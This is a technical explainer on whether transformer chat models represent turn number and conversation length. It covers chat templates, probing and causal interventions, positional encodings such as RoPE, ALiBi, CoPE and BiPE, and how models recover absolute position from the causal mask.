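# Whether Transformers Represent Turn Number and Conversation Length, and What Positional Encodings Contribute

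## Turn number, token position and step counters

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. Each message in a conversation, whether from the user or the assistant, is a turn, and a user turn plus the assistant turn that follows it is a round. The standard design does not store the current turn number, but the model might still infer it, or something close to it, from the text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, can test for this, but the results are easy to misread because several quantities rise together as a conversation goes on.

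### How a conversation reaches the model

Chat software keeps a conversation as a list of messages, each with text and a role: user, assistant, or system (for the developer's instructions). Before the model runs, a chat template turns this list into one sequence of tokens, using special tokens called turn delimiters to mark where turns start or end. Hugging Face stresses in its developer guide, *Chat templates*, that "the chat is still just a sequence of tokens".

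Chat templates differ even between models built from the same base model, such as the two Mistral-7B chat models that Hugging Face compares. One template puts a marker before and after each user message but has no opening marker for the assistant. The other puts a role marker before every message. Counting opening markers therefore gives the number of rounds in the first model and the number of turns in the second.

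Tool use makes turns harder to count. In the format that Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation describes, two header tokens enclose the role at the top of each message, and an end-of-turn token normally closes the message. But when the model calls a tool and waits for the result, it closes its message with an end-of-message token instead, and the tool's output comes back as a separate message with its own role. The number of headers then differs from the number of end-of-turn tokens.

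Many templates finish by opening an assistant turn and leaving it empty. The model continues from there, one token at a time.

The model normally keeps nothing from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history with every request. (A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation for a few minutes instead.) The developer can also write the earlier assistant messages by hand, so a program can give a model forty turns that never took place, and the token sequence can be identical to that of a real conversation.

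Inside the network, each token has a vector that passes up through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream: at any layer it is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers below. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. For token *t*, with residual vector $x_t$, a head computes a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$. It compares the query with a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ for each available token *j*, and the match determines how much of that token's value, $v_j = W_V x_j$, the head takes:

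$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The sums stop at *t* because the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. An earlier token's vectors therefore never change when later tokens arrive. As Hugging Face's *Caching* guide explains, this lets software save every key and value in a key-value cache. For each new token, the software computes one new query, key and value per head and appends the key and value to the cache.

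### Five quantities that rise together

Two hypothetical conversations are each exactly 2,000 tokens long, including delimiters, and both start with a user turn. One has 4 turns of 500 tokens each, as when someone pastes in a long draft and gets a long critique. The other is a quick back-and-forth with 40 turns of 50 tokens each. If both are stopped at the 1,770th token, each stops partway through an assistant turn.

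| Quantity at the 1,770th token | 4 turns of 500 | 40 turns of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Token position (counting from 0) | 1,769 | 1,769 |
| Place within the current turn | 270th token | 20th token |
| Turn number | 4 | 36 |
| Conversation length so far | 1,770 tokens | 1,770 tokens |
| Length still to come in this turn | 230 tokens | 30 tokens |

Token position and conversation length are nearly equal for the newest token, but a token's position stays fixed as the conversation grows. When both conversations reach their full length of 2,000 tokens, this token is still at position 1,769. Position can also be relative, meaning the distance between two tokens. RoPE, the most common positional encoding in current models, supplies position in this relative form.

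Position within a turn resets at every delimiter. A model could compute it from the distance to the most recent delimiter, without counting the earlier ones.

Unlike the other quantities in this section, the remaining length of a reply can only be estimated, because the rest of the reply does not exist yet. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as $r_t = T - t$, where *T* is the number of tokens in the finished reply and *t* is the number written so far. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the same grade-school maths problems ten times each, its reply lengths differed from the median for that problem by 30 tokens on average, an error that no estimate based on the prompt alone could remove.

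In the 40-turn conversation, turn number is the token position divided by 50 and rounded up, so someone who studied only conversations like that one could not tell whether a model represents turn number or token position. Comparing the two conversations separates these quantities. The same position can fall in turn 4 of the first conversation and turn 36 of the second, and turn 4 covers tokens 1,501 to 2,000 in the first but tokens 151 to 200 in the second.

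### What would count as a step counter

A program that numbers turns might look like this:

```
turn = 0
for message in conversation:
    turn = turn + 1
    answer(message, turn)
```

The variable `turn` is an explicit step counter, a stored value that the program increases by one at each step, keeps between steps and reads when needed. The program doesn't need a transcript to keep count, so `turn` is still 40 if someone deletes the first 30 messages after the 40th arrives.

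Another program could do without the variable and count the delimiters in the transcript whenever it needs the number. The two programs give the same answer in ordinary use, but after the deletion, the recounting program gives 10.

A transformer is much closer to the recounting program. If the residual stream at some token contains a turn number, earlier layers computed it for that token from the prefix (all tokens up to that point).

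In a possible intermediate case, one delimiter's vector holds a number, and the next delimiter gets it through attention and adds one. The architecture allows only a short chain of these updates. Attention in a given layer uses what earlier tokens held on entering that layer, so a number updated at one delimiter is available to the next only one layer higher. Each increment therefore uses up a layer, and Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers, would run out before the 40th turn. Attending to all the delimiters at once avoids this limit, but the model is then recounting. The other way to avoid it is to write the number into the conversation as text, as some systems do with the remaining token budget. That text can serve as an explicit counter in the transcript.

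The key-value cache persists while the model writes, but the software only appends to it, so it contains no hidden counter that each step overwrites. At the end of either example conversation, a layer with ordinary attention holds keys and values for 2,000 tokens, and the entry for the first token is the same as it was at the start. The text also determines everything in the cache. Merzouk and colleagues relied on this when they ran finished replies through the model again to collect its internal states, since the causal mask guarantees the same states as during writing. Some models also have sliding-window layers, which drop the oldest entries, so the cache in those layers is an incomplete record.

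The software around the network does keep one real counter, which counts tokens. *How the KV Cache Works in HuggingFace Transformers* (Wu, 2026) traces the code for Qwen3-0.6B. When a new token comes in, the software uses the number of tokens already in the cache as the new token's position, which then sets the rotation angles for RoPE. The network therefore receives a token index from outside, but the code has no such index for turns, and the two example conversations would get the same position numbers, 0 to 1,999.

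### Three grades of evidence

There are three grades of evidence that a model represents turn number. Turn number may be decodable from the model's activations, it may remain decodable under controls, or its representation may causally affect the model's behavior.

Decodable means that a probe can recover the quantity. To make a probe, the researcher runs the model over many conversations without changing its weights, records the activations *h* at some layer, and trains a small separate model to predict the quantity from them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear form as

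$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

where the researcher fits *W* and *b* to labelled examples. When the target is a plain number, *g* can simply leave its input unchanged. A probe with hidden layers of its own can find information in a more tangled form, as when Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, used a two-layer network to predict which of 1,024 positions a token occupied. The drawback is that a more powerful probe may be doing some of the computing itself.

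This standard is easy to meet. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels, so researchers also run control tasks, which give each word type a random label and measure how well the probe learns those labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes these tasks briefly. Models also encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when the experimenters had distributed it as random noise.

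A quantity is decodable under controls if a probe can still recover it when correlated quantities are held fixed. A probe for turn number trained only on conversations with 50-token turns might learn token position instead. At the 1,770th token of the 4-turn conversation, it would then output 36 rather than 4. A better design mixes turn lengths in the training data and then compares tokens at the same position with different turn numbers.

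Merzouk and colleagues applied several such controls to predictions of how many tokens remained. On the maths problems, always guessing the median missed by 70 tokens on average. An estimate made at the end of the prompt, then reduced by one for each token written, missed by 44, and a probe that read the model's state at every token missed by 37. The probe's advantage over the countdown shows that the states hold more than an initial estimate and a count of tokens so far. Other checks gave weaker support. The probe's estimate jumped by 73 tokens on average when a model wrote "Wait" and began to correct itself, but a probe that had only learned to add tokens at the word "Wait" would do the same. Probes trained on exercises in which the model counts up or down to a given number had learned something about those exercises, but they failed in all 22 tests on ordinary-language data.

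Causal evidence requires the researcher to change the representation and see whether behaviour changes. One method is patching. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, describe it as running the model on a source input and a target input, then replacing part of the target's activations with the source's:

$$h^{\,l}_{\text{target},\,i} \leftarrow h^{\,l}_{\text{source},\,i}$$

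for token *i* at layer *l*. The model then finishes its computation. If the output moves towards the one it gave for the source, the patched activations influence it. With the example conversations, one could patch from the 40-turn conversation into the 4-turn one and ask how many turns there have been, though the patch would also carry over every other difference between the two, such as topic and place within the turn. Another method is ablation, which removes a direction from the activations, usually the one a probe has found. Steering adds a multiple of that direction instead.

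Even when a probe works under controls, an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses what the probe decodes. The clearest evidence comes from *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, in which Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. Nesting depth is much like a turn counter, since it goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could decode depth, with a correlation of about 0.67 between its predictions and the true depth, but ablating the depth direction did not lower accuracy at all. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

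The models needed to find the latest unclosed bracket, which did not require the depth. Similarly, a chat model could tell whose turn it is from the latest delimiter, without the number of delimiters. However, I would not rely too heavily on the bracket result.

The paper's networks had two layers with one attention head each. Further tests on the queries and keys suggest that attention uses the depth and distance directions to find the matching bracket.

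The mismatch also appears in larger models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded the relation between a concept and its parent category in all four models it tested. In Qwen3 14B, the directions representing that relation often only weakly controlled the words the model predicted, whereas two Llama models scored relatively well on both measures. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features most closely aligned with a probe for separating true statements from false ones need not be the ones the model uses.

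A failed probe is not conclusive either. Huang and Chang studied an image model trained to count shapes. In its middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the parts of the image that contained a shape. Yet patching one of those parts from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probe accuracy was above 90%, but patching had no effect.

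Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along their probe's direction. At layer 24, the average reply ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. At layer 8, steering meant to lengthen replies shortened them. They did not test random directions for comparison. As they acknowledge, the results show that the direction can control length. Steering alone cannot show whether the model normally uses that direction, which would have to be tested with patching or ablation.

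Even good causal evidence that a model uses turn number would not show that it keeps a step counter, because it could recompute the number at every token. Telling the two apart takes a more specific intervention. Changing `turn` from 3 to 7 while the program above is running makes every later value too high by 4. Altering the number at one delimiter should shift the later ones in the same way if the model passes a count from delimiter to delimiter, but leave them unchanged if it recounts the delimiters each time.

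## What positional encodings tell a model

Attention scores compare tokens by content, regardless of position. If the earlier tokens in a conversation swapped places but kept their vectors, the newest token's query would match each key exactly as before. A positional encoding makes the order matter. The common encodings all count tokens, either from the start of the sequence or between two tokens, so any link to turn number is indirect.

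### Embeddings added to the input

The original transformer, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), adds a position vector $p_t$ to the embedding $e_t$ of each token before the first layer, so the residual stream starts as $x_t = e_t + p_t$. The position vector consists of sines and cosines:

$$p_t[2i] = \sin(\omega_i t), \qquad p_t[2i+1] = \cos(\omega_i t), \qquad \omega_i = 10000^{-2i/D}$$

Here *D* is the width of the residual stream. Each sine-cosine pair behaves like a clock hand. The fastest goes round once in about 6.3 tokens, and the slowest takes almost 63,000. A single hand leaves the position ambiguous, but all the hands together identify it.

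Moving *k* tokens ahead rotates each hand by the angle $\omega_i k$, wherever it started. One fixed matrix therefore converts the encoding of any position into the encoding *k* tokens later, which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves with the addition formulas for sine and cosine. This gives a head a simple way to look a set distance back. The dot product of two position vectors also depends only on their distance, as the survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) notes:

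$$p_t \cdot p_j = \sum_i \cos\big(\omega_i (t-j)\big)$$

But an actual attention head first multiplies the position vectors, mixed with the content, by the learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which need not preserve the property.

The alternative is a learned embedding, a table with one trained vector per position, which GPT-3 used. Such a table has no entry for positions beyond its end. The two versions performed almost identically in the 2017 experiments, and the designers chose sines and cosines hoping the model would handle sequences longer than any in training. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) found in *Train Short, Test Long* that it mostly does not. A sinusoidal model trained on 512 tokens kept improving for about 20 extra tokens and got worse after about 50.

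Either kind of embedding puts absolute position in the residual stream before the first layer, so a probe that recovers token position from such a model may only be reading the embedding.

### ALiBi

Press and colleagues proposed leaving the input alone and changing the attention scores. Their method, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(t-j)$$

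The slope *m* is fixed before training and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Press and colleagues found that a 1.3-billion-parameter ALiBi model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens predicted text in 2,048-token sequences as well as a sinusoidal model trained at that longer length.

The penalty strongly favours recent tokens. In a head with slope 1/2, a token 50 places back loses 25 points, which multiplies its attention weight by $e^{-25}$. Even with slope 1/256, the first token of a 2,000-token conversation loses 7.8 points by the end, so it gets about 1/2,500 of the weight of an equally good match at the current token. This would make it hard for an ALiBi head to give every turn delimiter in a long conversation the same weight.

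### RoPE

RoPE also works inside attention. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Before comparing a query with a key, the model rotates every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a head of dimension *d*, pair *i* rotates by

$$g_i = \theta^{-2(i-1)/d} \quad \text{radians per token}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, d/2$$

where θ is a constant called the base.

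Suppose that for one pair the query arrow has length $|q|$ and angle *a*, and the key arrow has length $|k|$ and angle *b*. RoPE adds $t g_i$ to the query's angle and $j g_i$ to the key's. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them:

$$|q||k|\cos\big((a + t g_i) - (b + j g_i)\big) = |q||k|\cos\big(a - b + (t-j)\,g_i\big)$$

The positions *t* and *j* now appear only as the difference *t* − *j*. The full score is the sum of these terms, one for each pair, so it also depends on position only through this difference.

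A head of dimension 128 has 64 pairs. The original base was 10,000, and models including Llama 3 raised it to 500,000.

| Pair | Tokens per full rotation, base 10,000 | Tokens per full rotation, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 17 | 63 | 167 |
| 33 | 628 | 4,443 |
| 49 | 6,283 | 118,000 |
| 64 (slowest) | 54,000 | 2.6 million |

As with sinusoidal encodings, a single pair is not enough to determine the distance between two tokens. After 44 tokens, the fastest pair has made seven rotations and is almost exactly back where it started, while pair 17 has completed only about 70% of one rotation.

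RoPE, unlike ALiBi, has no built-in preference for recent tokens. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) showed that whether attention fades with distance depends on the queries and keys, although RoPE's inventors had argued that it would fade. For any query and any distance, there is a key that makes attention peak at that distance. With random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected attention score is zero at every distance.

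RoPE and ALiBi also add no position to the value vectors, which carry the information a head copies. When a RoPE head attends to a delimiter 49 tokens back, the distance affects how much the head copies from the delimiter's value vector, but RoPE doesn't add the distance to that vector. In a model with learned or sinusoidal embeddings, the value vector could include the delimiter's own position, and the head would copy that too.

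### What fast and slow pairs do

Barbero and colleagues examined Google's Gemma 7B, which has 128 pairs in each head, and measured the average length of each pair's arrows. That length limits how much the pair can add to the attention score. The slow pairs had by far the longest arrows in every layer, and the fast pairs mattered mainly in the first and last layers.

The heads that relied on fast pairs attended by position alone. In the first layer, one head made each token attend to itself and another made each token attend to the one before. A head can attend to the previous token by giving every token the same key and setting the query to that key rotated by one step, so that RoPE aligns the query with the previous token's key. Fast pairs suit this because they lose that alignment within a token or two. Barbero and colleagues proved that a NoPE head, which has no positional encoding, cannot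 learn this pattern. In a sequence that repeats one token, all its keys are identical, so it cannot attend to one more than the others.

Slow pairs are better for matching content because their rotation changes little with distance. Over 2,000 tokens, the slowest pair in the table rotates by 13 degrees with base 10,000 and by 0.3 degrees with base 500,000. Recognising a turn delimiter wherever it occurs requires this kind of matching. A head can also combine content and position. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the BOS token. A similar head could detect that a turn has just begun.

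Arrow length shows only how much a pair could contribute. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, 2025) adds causal evidence. Restricting which frequencies the heads could use changed performance on tasks designed to need only position or only content.

Even the slow pairs rotate substantially over long distances. With base 10,000, the slowest pair completes more than two turns over 128,000 tokens, so a good match in content can look like a bad one. This may be why a larger base helps with long texts. Barbero and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, p-RoPE, which leaves the slowest pairs unrotated. They trained 2-billion-parameter models and compared perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 4.44 with the slowest quarter unrotated, 4.46 with ordinary RoPE and 4.86 with NoPE. On a second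 dataset, p-RoPE and RoPE were nearly equal. The gains are small and were measured at a context of only 8,000 tokens, but they suggest that the slowest rotations were not providing much useful information about position.

Training data also affects which pairs a model uses. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) argues that the best frequency for dependencies spread over a width *W* is proportional to 1/*W*. By this rule, the best frequency for dependencies that span a 500-token turn is one-tenth of the best frequency for those that span a 50-token turn. *LeRoPE* (2026) makes the frequencies trainable, with one learned number per pair. It beat fixed RoPE at every model size tested, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters.

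### Stretching RoPE for longer contexts

When a RoPE model processes text longer than its training length, its slowly rotating pairs of dimensions reach angles that did not occur in training. The simplest fix, position interpolation, divides every pair's rotation speed by *s*, the factor by which the context grows. This keeps the angles within the trained range but makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, because that distinction depends on the fast pairs.

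YaRN, by Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, treats the pairs differently according to their wavelength $\lambda_i = 2\pi/g_i$, the number of tokens per rotation. *Resonance RoPE* (2024) writes the rule as

$$\hat\lambda_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,s\lambda_i + \gamma_i\lambda_i$$

$$\gamma_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lambda_i < L/\beta \\ 0 & \text{if } \lambda_i > L/\alpha \\ \dfrac{L/\lambda_i - \alpha}{\beta - \alpha} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

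where *L* is the training length, and α = 1 and β = 32 work well for Llama models. Take a model with base 10,000 and 128-dimensional heads, trained on 4,096 tokens. YaRN leaves its 21 fastest pairs alone, slows its 18 slowest by the full factor *s*, and slows the 25 in between by smaller amounts. YaRN also adjusts the scale of the attention scores. Peng and colleagues report that it needs a tenth of the training tokens of earlier methods. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, fits these methods into a single template and also covers LongRoPE, which learns its scaling factors.

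Stretching changes the distance that a given angle represents. With *s* = 4, the slowest pairs rotate as far over 2,000 tokens as they used to over 500. A model that estimated the length of a conversation from those pairs would underestimate it by a factor of four until further training corrected the error. It could still use the fast pairs to identify the immediately preceding token.

### The same signal for 4 turns and for 40

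Both example conversations use positions 0 to 1,999, so their positional signals are identical, although one is in its 4th turn and the other in its 40th. A sinusoidal or learned encoding adds the same vector to the final token of each. ALiBi applies the same 2,000 penalties, from 0 for the final token itself to 1,999*m* for the first token. RoPE rotates the queries and keys by the same angles.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) showed in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that RoPE models get some absolute position information from sources other than RoPE, chiefly the causal mask. But the mask is also the same in both conversations, so any information the model has about turn number must come from the content of the tokens, especially the delimiters.

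Suppose each turn opens with one delimiter token. The 4-turn conversation has delimiters at positions 0, 500, 1,000 and 1,500, and the 40-turn conversation has one every 50 tokens up to 1,950. Once a head can recognise delimiters, a positional encoding can help it pick out the latest one, which is 499 tokens back in the 4-turn conversation and 49 back in the 40-turn one. However, that distance does not give the turn number.

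Even finding the latest delimiter is awkward when position is measured in tokens. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024) give an argument in *Contextual Position Encoding* that applies here. Suppose a delimiter's content gives it an attention score Δ points higher than an ordinary token's, and each token of distance subtracts δ points. At the end of the 4-turn conversation, the latest delimiter outscores the current token only if Δ is more than 499δ. A small δ makes this easy but makes successive delimiters hard to tell apart. With δ = 0.01, the previous delimiter in the 40-turn conversation scores only half a point less than the latest one and gets 61% as much attention. A larger δ would separate them better but would require a larger Δ.

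### Encodings that count larger units

Some researchers have built turns into the encoding itself. Bao, He and colleagues (2019), in *PLATO*, trained a dialogue model at Baidu whose input is the sum of four embeddings:

$$x_t = e_t + r_{\text{role}} + u_{n-N} + p_{\text{place}}$$

The terms stand for the token, the speaker, the turn and the place within the turn. *n* is the turn that contains the token, and *N* is the turn the model is writing. The reply always has turn index 0, the message before it has −1, and so on, so the 4th and 40th turns both have index 0 while the model is writing them. Bao and colleagues chose relative numbering so that the round number would not interfere with the reply.

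If the whole conversation fitted in the context, the oldest index would still give the number of turns. But PLATO accepted at most 256 tokens of context. With 50-token turns, only five earlier turns would fit, so the oldest index would stay at −5 after the sixth turn. The paper's main comparison is between versions of the model with and without a variable for the intent of a reply. Both versions keep the turn embeddings, so the comparison doesn't measure what those embeddings contributed.

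Contextual position encoding (CoPE), from Golovneva and colleagues, lets the model learn what to count. For each query and earlier key, it computes a gate between 0 and 1, then adds up the gates between the two tokens to get a position:

$$g_{t,j} = \sigma(q_t \cdot k_j), \qquad p_{t,j} = \sum_{i=j}^{t} g_{t,i}$$

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If every gate is 1, the result is ordinary token distance plus one. If the gates open only at full stops, it counts sentences. Since $p_{t,j}$ can be fractional, the model blends the learned vectors for the two nearest whole numbers:

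$$e[p] = (p - \lfloor p \rfloor)\, e[\lceil p \rceil] + (1 - p + \lfloor p \rfloor)\, e[\lfloor p \rfloor]$$

It then adds the blend to the key before computing attention. Each head has its own gates, so one head can count words while another counts paragraphs.

If a head's gates opened only at the delimiters that begin turns, the contextual position of the first token would equal the turn number, 4 in one example and 40 in the other. The gates at all other tokens would have to be very close to 0. If each were just 0.01, the 1,960 ordinary tokens in the 40-turn conversation would add almost 20 to the count.

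Golovneva and colleagues tested CoPE on small artificial tasks and on ordinary text. In one task, which resembles finding the latest delimiter, the model reads a string of write, ignore and read instructions and must recall the bit that followed the most recent write. In another, it must count how many times a variable has gone up since its last reset.

| Test | Best token-based encoding tested | CoPE |
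|---|---|---|
| Recall the latest write, usual distances (error) | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Recall the latest write, longer distances (error) | 20.3% | 4.9% |
| Count increments, one variable (error) | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Count increments, five variables (error) | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 23.8 | 23.5 |
| Code (perplexity) | 4.1 | 3.9 |

CoPE improves results greatly on tasks that require counting and modestly on ordinary text. The finding most relevant to turn number comes from the Wikipedia model's attention maps. Some heads had learned to attend more to the current paragraph or section, with attention dropping at newlines and section titles, although nobody had labelled these boundaries. A chat model with CoPE might learn to count delimiters in the same way, but the experiments used no conversations, and the Wikipedia model had only 124 million parameters.

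Bilevel positional encoding (BiPE), from He, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Two Stones Hit One Bird*, fixes the units in advance. It cuts the text into segments at full stops and newlines. An absolute embedding marks each token's place within its segment, and a relative encoding measures the distance between segments. For a query in segment *n* and a key in segment *m*, the RoPE version computes

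$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t^\top R^{\,m-n} k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *R* is the RoPE rotation for one step. All tokens in a segment share one rotation, so the fastest pair now moves by one radian per sentence.

BiPE is based on the observation that longer texts have more sentences, but not longer sentences. In a collection of books, most sentences had fewer than 50 tokens even in texts of about 120,000 tokens, while the number of sentences rose to about 10,000. He et al. trained models on 1,024-token sequences and tested them on longer sequences from books. At 4,096 tokens, perplexity was 19.7 with BiPE-RoPE and 158 with plain RoPE. At 8,192 tokens, it was 25.2 with the ALiBi version of BiPE and 28.6 with plain ALiBi. After fine-tuning on seven long-text tasks, BiPE-RoPE averaged 22.4 points and RoPE averaged 18.4. Fixed-length segments did worse than natural ones, so the gain comes partly from using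 the text's own boundaries.

BiPE's segments are sentences and lines, but they could be turns instead. The table shows the distance between the first and last tokens of each example conversation under each encoding, using turns as BiPE's segments and ignoring PLATO's context limit.

| Encoding | Unit counted | 4-turn conversation | 40-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE or ALiBi | Token | 1,999 | 1,999 |
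| PLATO's turn embeddings | Turn | 3 | 39 |
| CoPE with gates open only at opening delimiters | Delimiter | 4 | 40 |
| BiPE with turns as segments | Turn | 3 | 39 |

### Designs in 2025 and 2026

Chat models have not adopted turn indices. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* summarises the designs of open-weight language models up to late November 2026, and none of the 2026 entries mentions turn embeddings, CoPE or BiPE. Most of these models use some form of RoPE, but many no longer use it in every layer.

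| Model | Attention layers | Positional encoding |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 4.1, 30B | 64 full | RoPE |
| Google Gemma 4, 31B | 50 sliding-window, 10 global | p-RoPE in global layers |
| Meta's 816B model, October 2026 | 46 sliding-window, 16 global | RoPE in sliding-window layers, NoPE in global layers |
| Mistral's 1T model, October 2026 | 72 sparse | Three LeRoPE layers to each NoPE layer |
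| Thinking Machines Lab's 975B model, July 2026 | 55 sliding-window, 11 global | Learned bias for each distance |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, 2.8T | 69 linear, 24 full | NoPE in full layers |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 linear, 16 full | RoPE on some of the pairs in full layers |

Raschka explains that a NoPE layer has no position embedding or rotation but keeps the causal mask. Models can recover some information about position from the mask alone.

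Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, tested why mixing RoPE and NoPE helps. They trained models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters on 4,000-token texts. The mixture gave better predictions than RoPE alone, even within the training length. Within each layer, a ratio of three RoPE heads to one NoPE head worked best in most cases. A higher proportion of NoPE heads made the models worse on texts longer than those in training. Their explanation is that a few NoPE heads find relevant tokens at any distance, while the RoPE majority, which is sensitive to position, filters out noise.

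The common arrangement of RoPE in sliding-window layers and NoPE in global layers splits the information that turn counting would need. With a 1,024-token window, the last token in a sliding-window layer can attend to 2 of the 4 opening delimiters in one example and 20 of the 40 in the other, and RoPE encodes how far back these are. The global layers can attend to every delimiter but have no encoding of distance. Lower layers can still pass positional information up to them, and a plain count of delimiters may not require distances.

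Linear-attention layers, as in Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, are a larger departure. They don't keep a key and value for every earlier token. Instead they keep a matrix of fixed size and update it at each step. In simplified form,

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{j \le t} (\alpha_{j+1} \cdots \alpha_t)(q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

where $o_t$ is the layer's output and the gate $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, depends on the current token. An old token's influence shrinks by the product of all the gates since. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the gates as a positional bias that depends on the data. If the gate were 1 at ordinary tokens and 0.5 at opening delimiters, everything said earlier would count half as much with each new turn, whether the turn was 50 tokens long or 500. This is close to CoPE with gates that open at delimiters.

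The matrix $S_t$ also gives the model a stored value that it updates as it processes tokens, which a key-value cache does not. If every gate were 1 and a layer wrote the same key and value at each opening delimiter and nothing elsewhere, $S_t$ would hold 4 copies at the end of one conversation and 40 at the end of the other. That would be an explicit step counter, at least while the model reads, but software that reprocesses the full history for each request would still rebuild it from the transcript. Liu and colleagues tested their hybrids on language modelling, retrieval and tracking facts through a story, which doesn't settle whether training on conversations produces a turn counter in these layers.

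## How models recover absolute position from the causal mask

RoPE encodes only the distances between tokens, and NoPE models have no positional encoding, but both kinds of model still contain some information about absolute position, mostly because of the causal mask. The mask lets the first token attend only to itself and the 1,770th attend to 1,770 tokens, so attention averages over a different number of vectors at each position. A model that recovers the newest token's position has a rough measure of the conversation's length.

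### Models trained without positional encodings

Haviv and colleagues trained NoPE models from scratch and compared them with models that differed only in having learned embeddings, sinusoidal embeddings or ALiBi. The largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and a context length of 1,024 tokens. At that size, the NoPE model reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned embeddings, 12.93 for sinusoidal embeddings and 12.51 for ALiBi.

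They then trained a separate probe on each layer to predict a token's position, and measured the average error. In the first layer of the NoPE model, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers the probes could locate tokens, and by the middle layers they did about as well as those on the model with learned embeddings. Their predictions became less precise later in the text. In all the models, much of the positional information disappeared in the final layers.

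Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens come before each one. To test this, they trained a model without a causal mask, so that every token attends to the whole text, to fill in hidden words. Its perplexity was 147 without a positional encoding and about 4 with any of the three encodings.

In another test, they shuffled the tokens before a chosen token, and the NoPE model's loss (its prediction error) rose from about 4 to about 11. They concluded that the model uses its positional information. It certainly uses word order, which a NoPE model can only get from the mask, but a model could be sensitive to word order without representing absolute position.

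### The 1/t construction

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that a single NoPE layer can compute absolute position. They set the weights by hand and needed only three coordinates of the residual stream. At the input, these are (1, 1, 0) for the BOS token and (1, 0, 0) for every other token.

One attention head does most of the work. Its keys depend only on the first coordinate, so they are all identical, and the *t*-th token gives each of the *t* tokens it can see a weight of 1/*t*. Its values depend only on the second coordinate, so BOS has value 1 and everything else has value 0. The head writes the weighted sum into the third coordinate:

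$$o_t = \frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t}$$

The feedforward sublayer, a small network that follows attention in each layer, then converts 1/*t* into *t*. Later layers can use *t* to compute distances between tokens, as a second theorem in the paper shows.

The signal, 1/*t*, falls from 0.1 at the 10th token to about 0.00056 at the 1,770th. Many language models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Around the 1,770th token, about 12 neighbouring positions would round to the same value. This rounding is too coarse to tell adjacent tokens apart but precise enough to estimate the length of a conversation.

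The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained NoPE models with about 107 million parameters on tasks such as copying and addition. The attention patterns were most like those of models with T5's relative encoding, which adds a learned number to the attention score for each range of distances. They were least like those of models with absolute embeddings or RoPE. But the second theorem derives distances from absolute positions, so attention that looks relative could still depend on an absolute position computed earlier.

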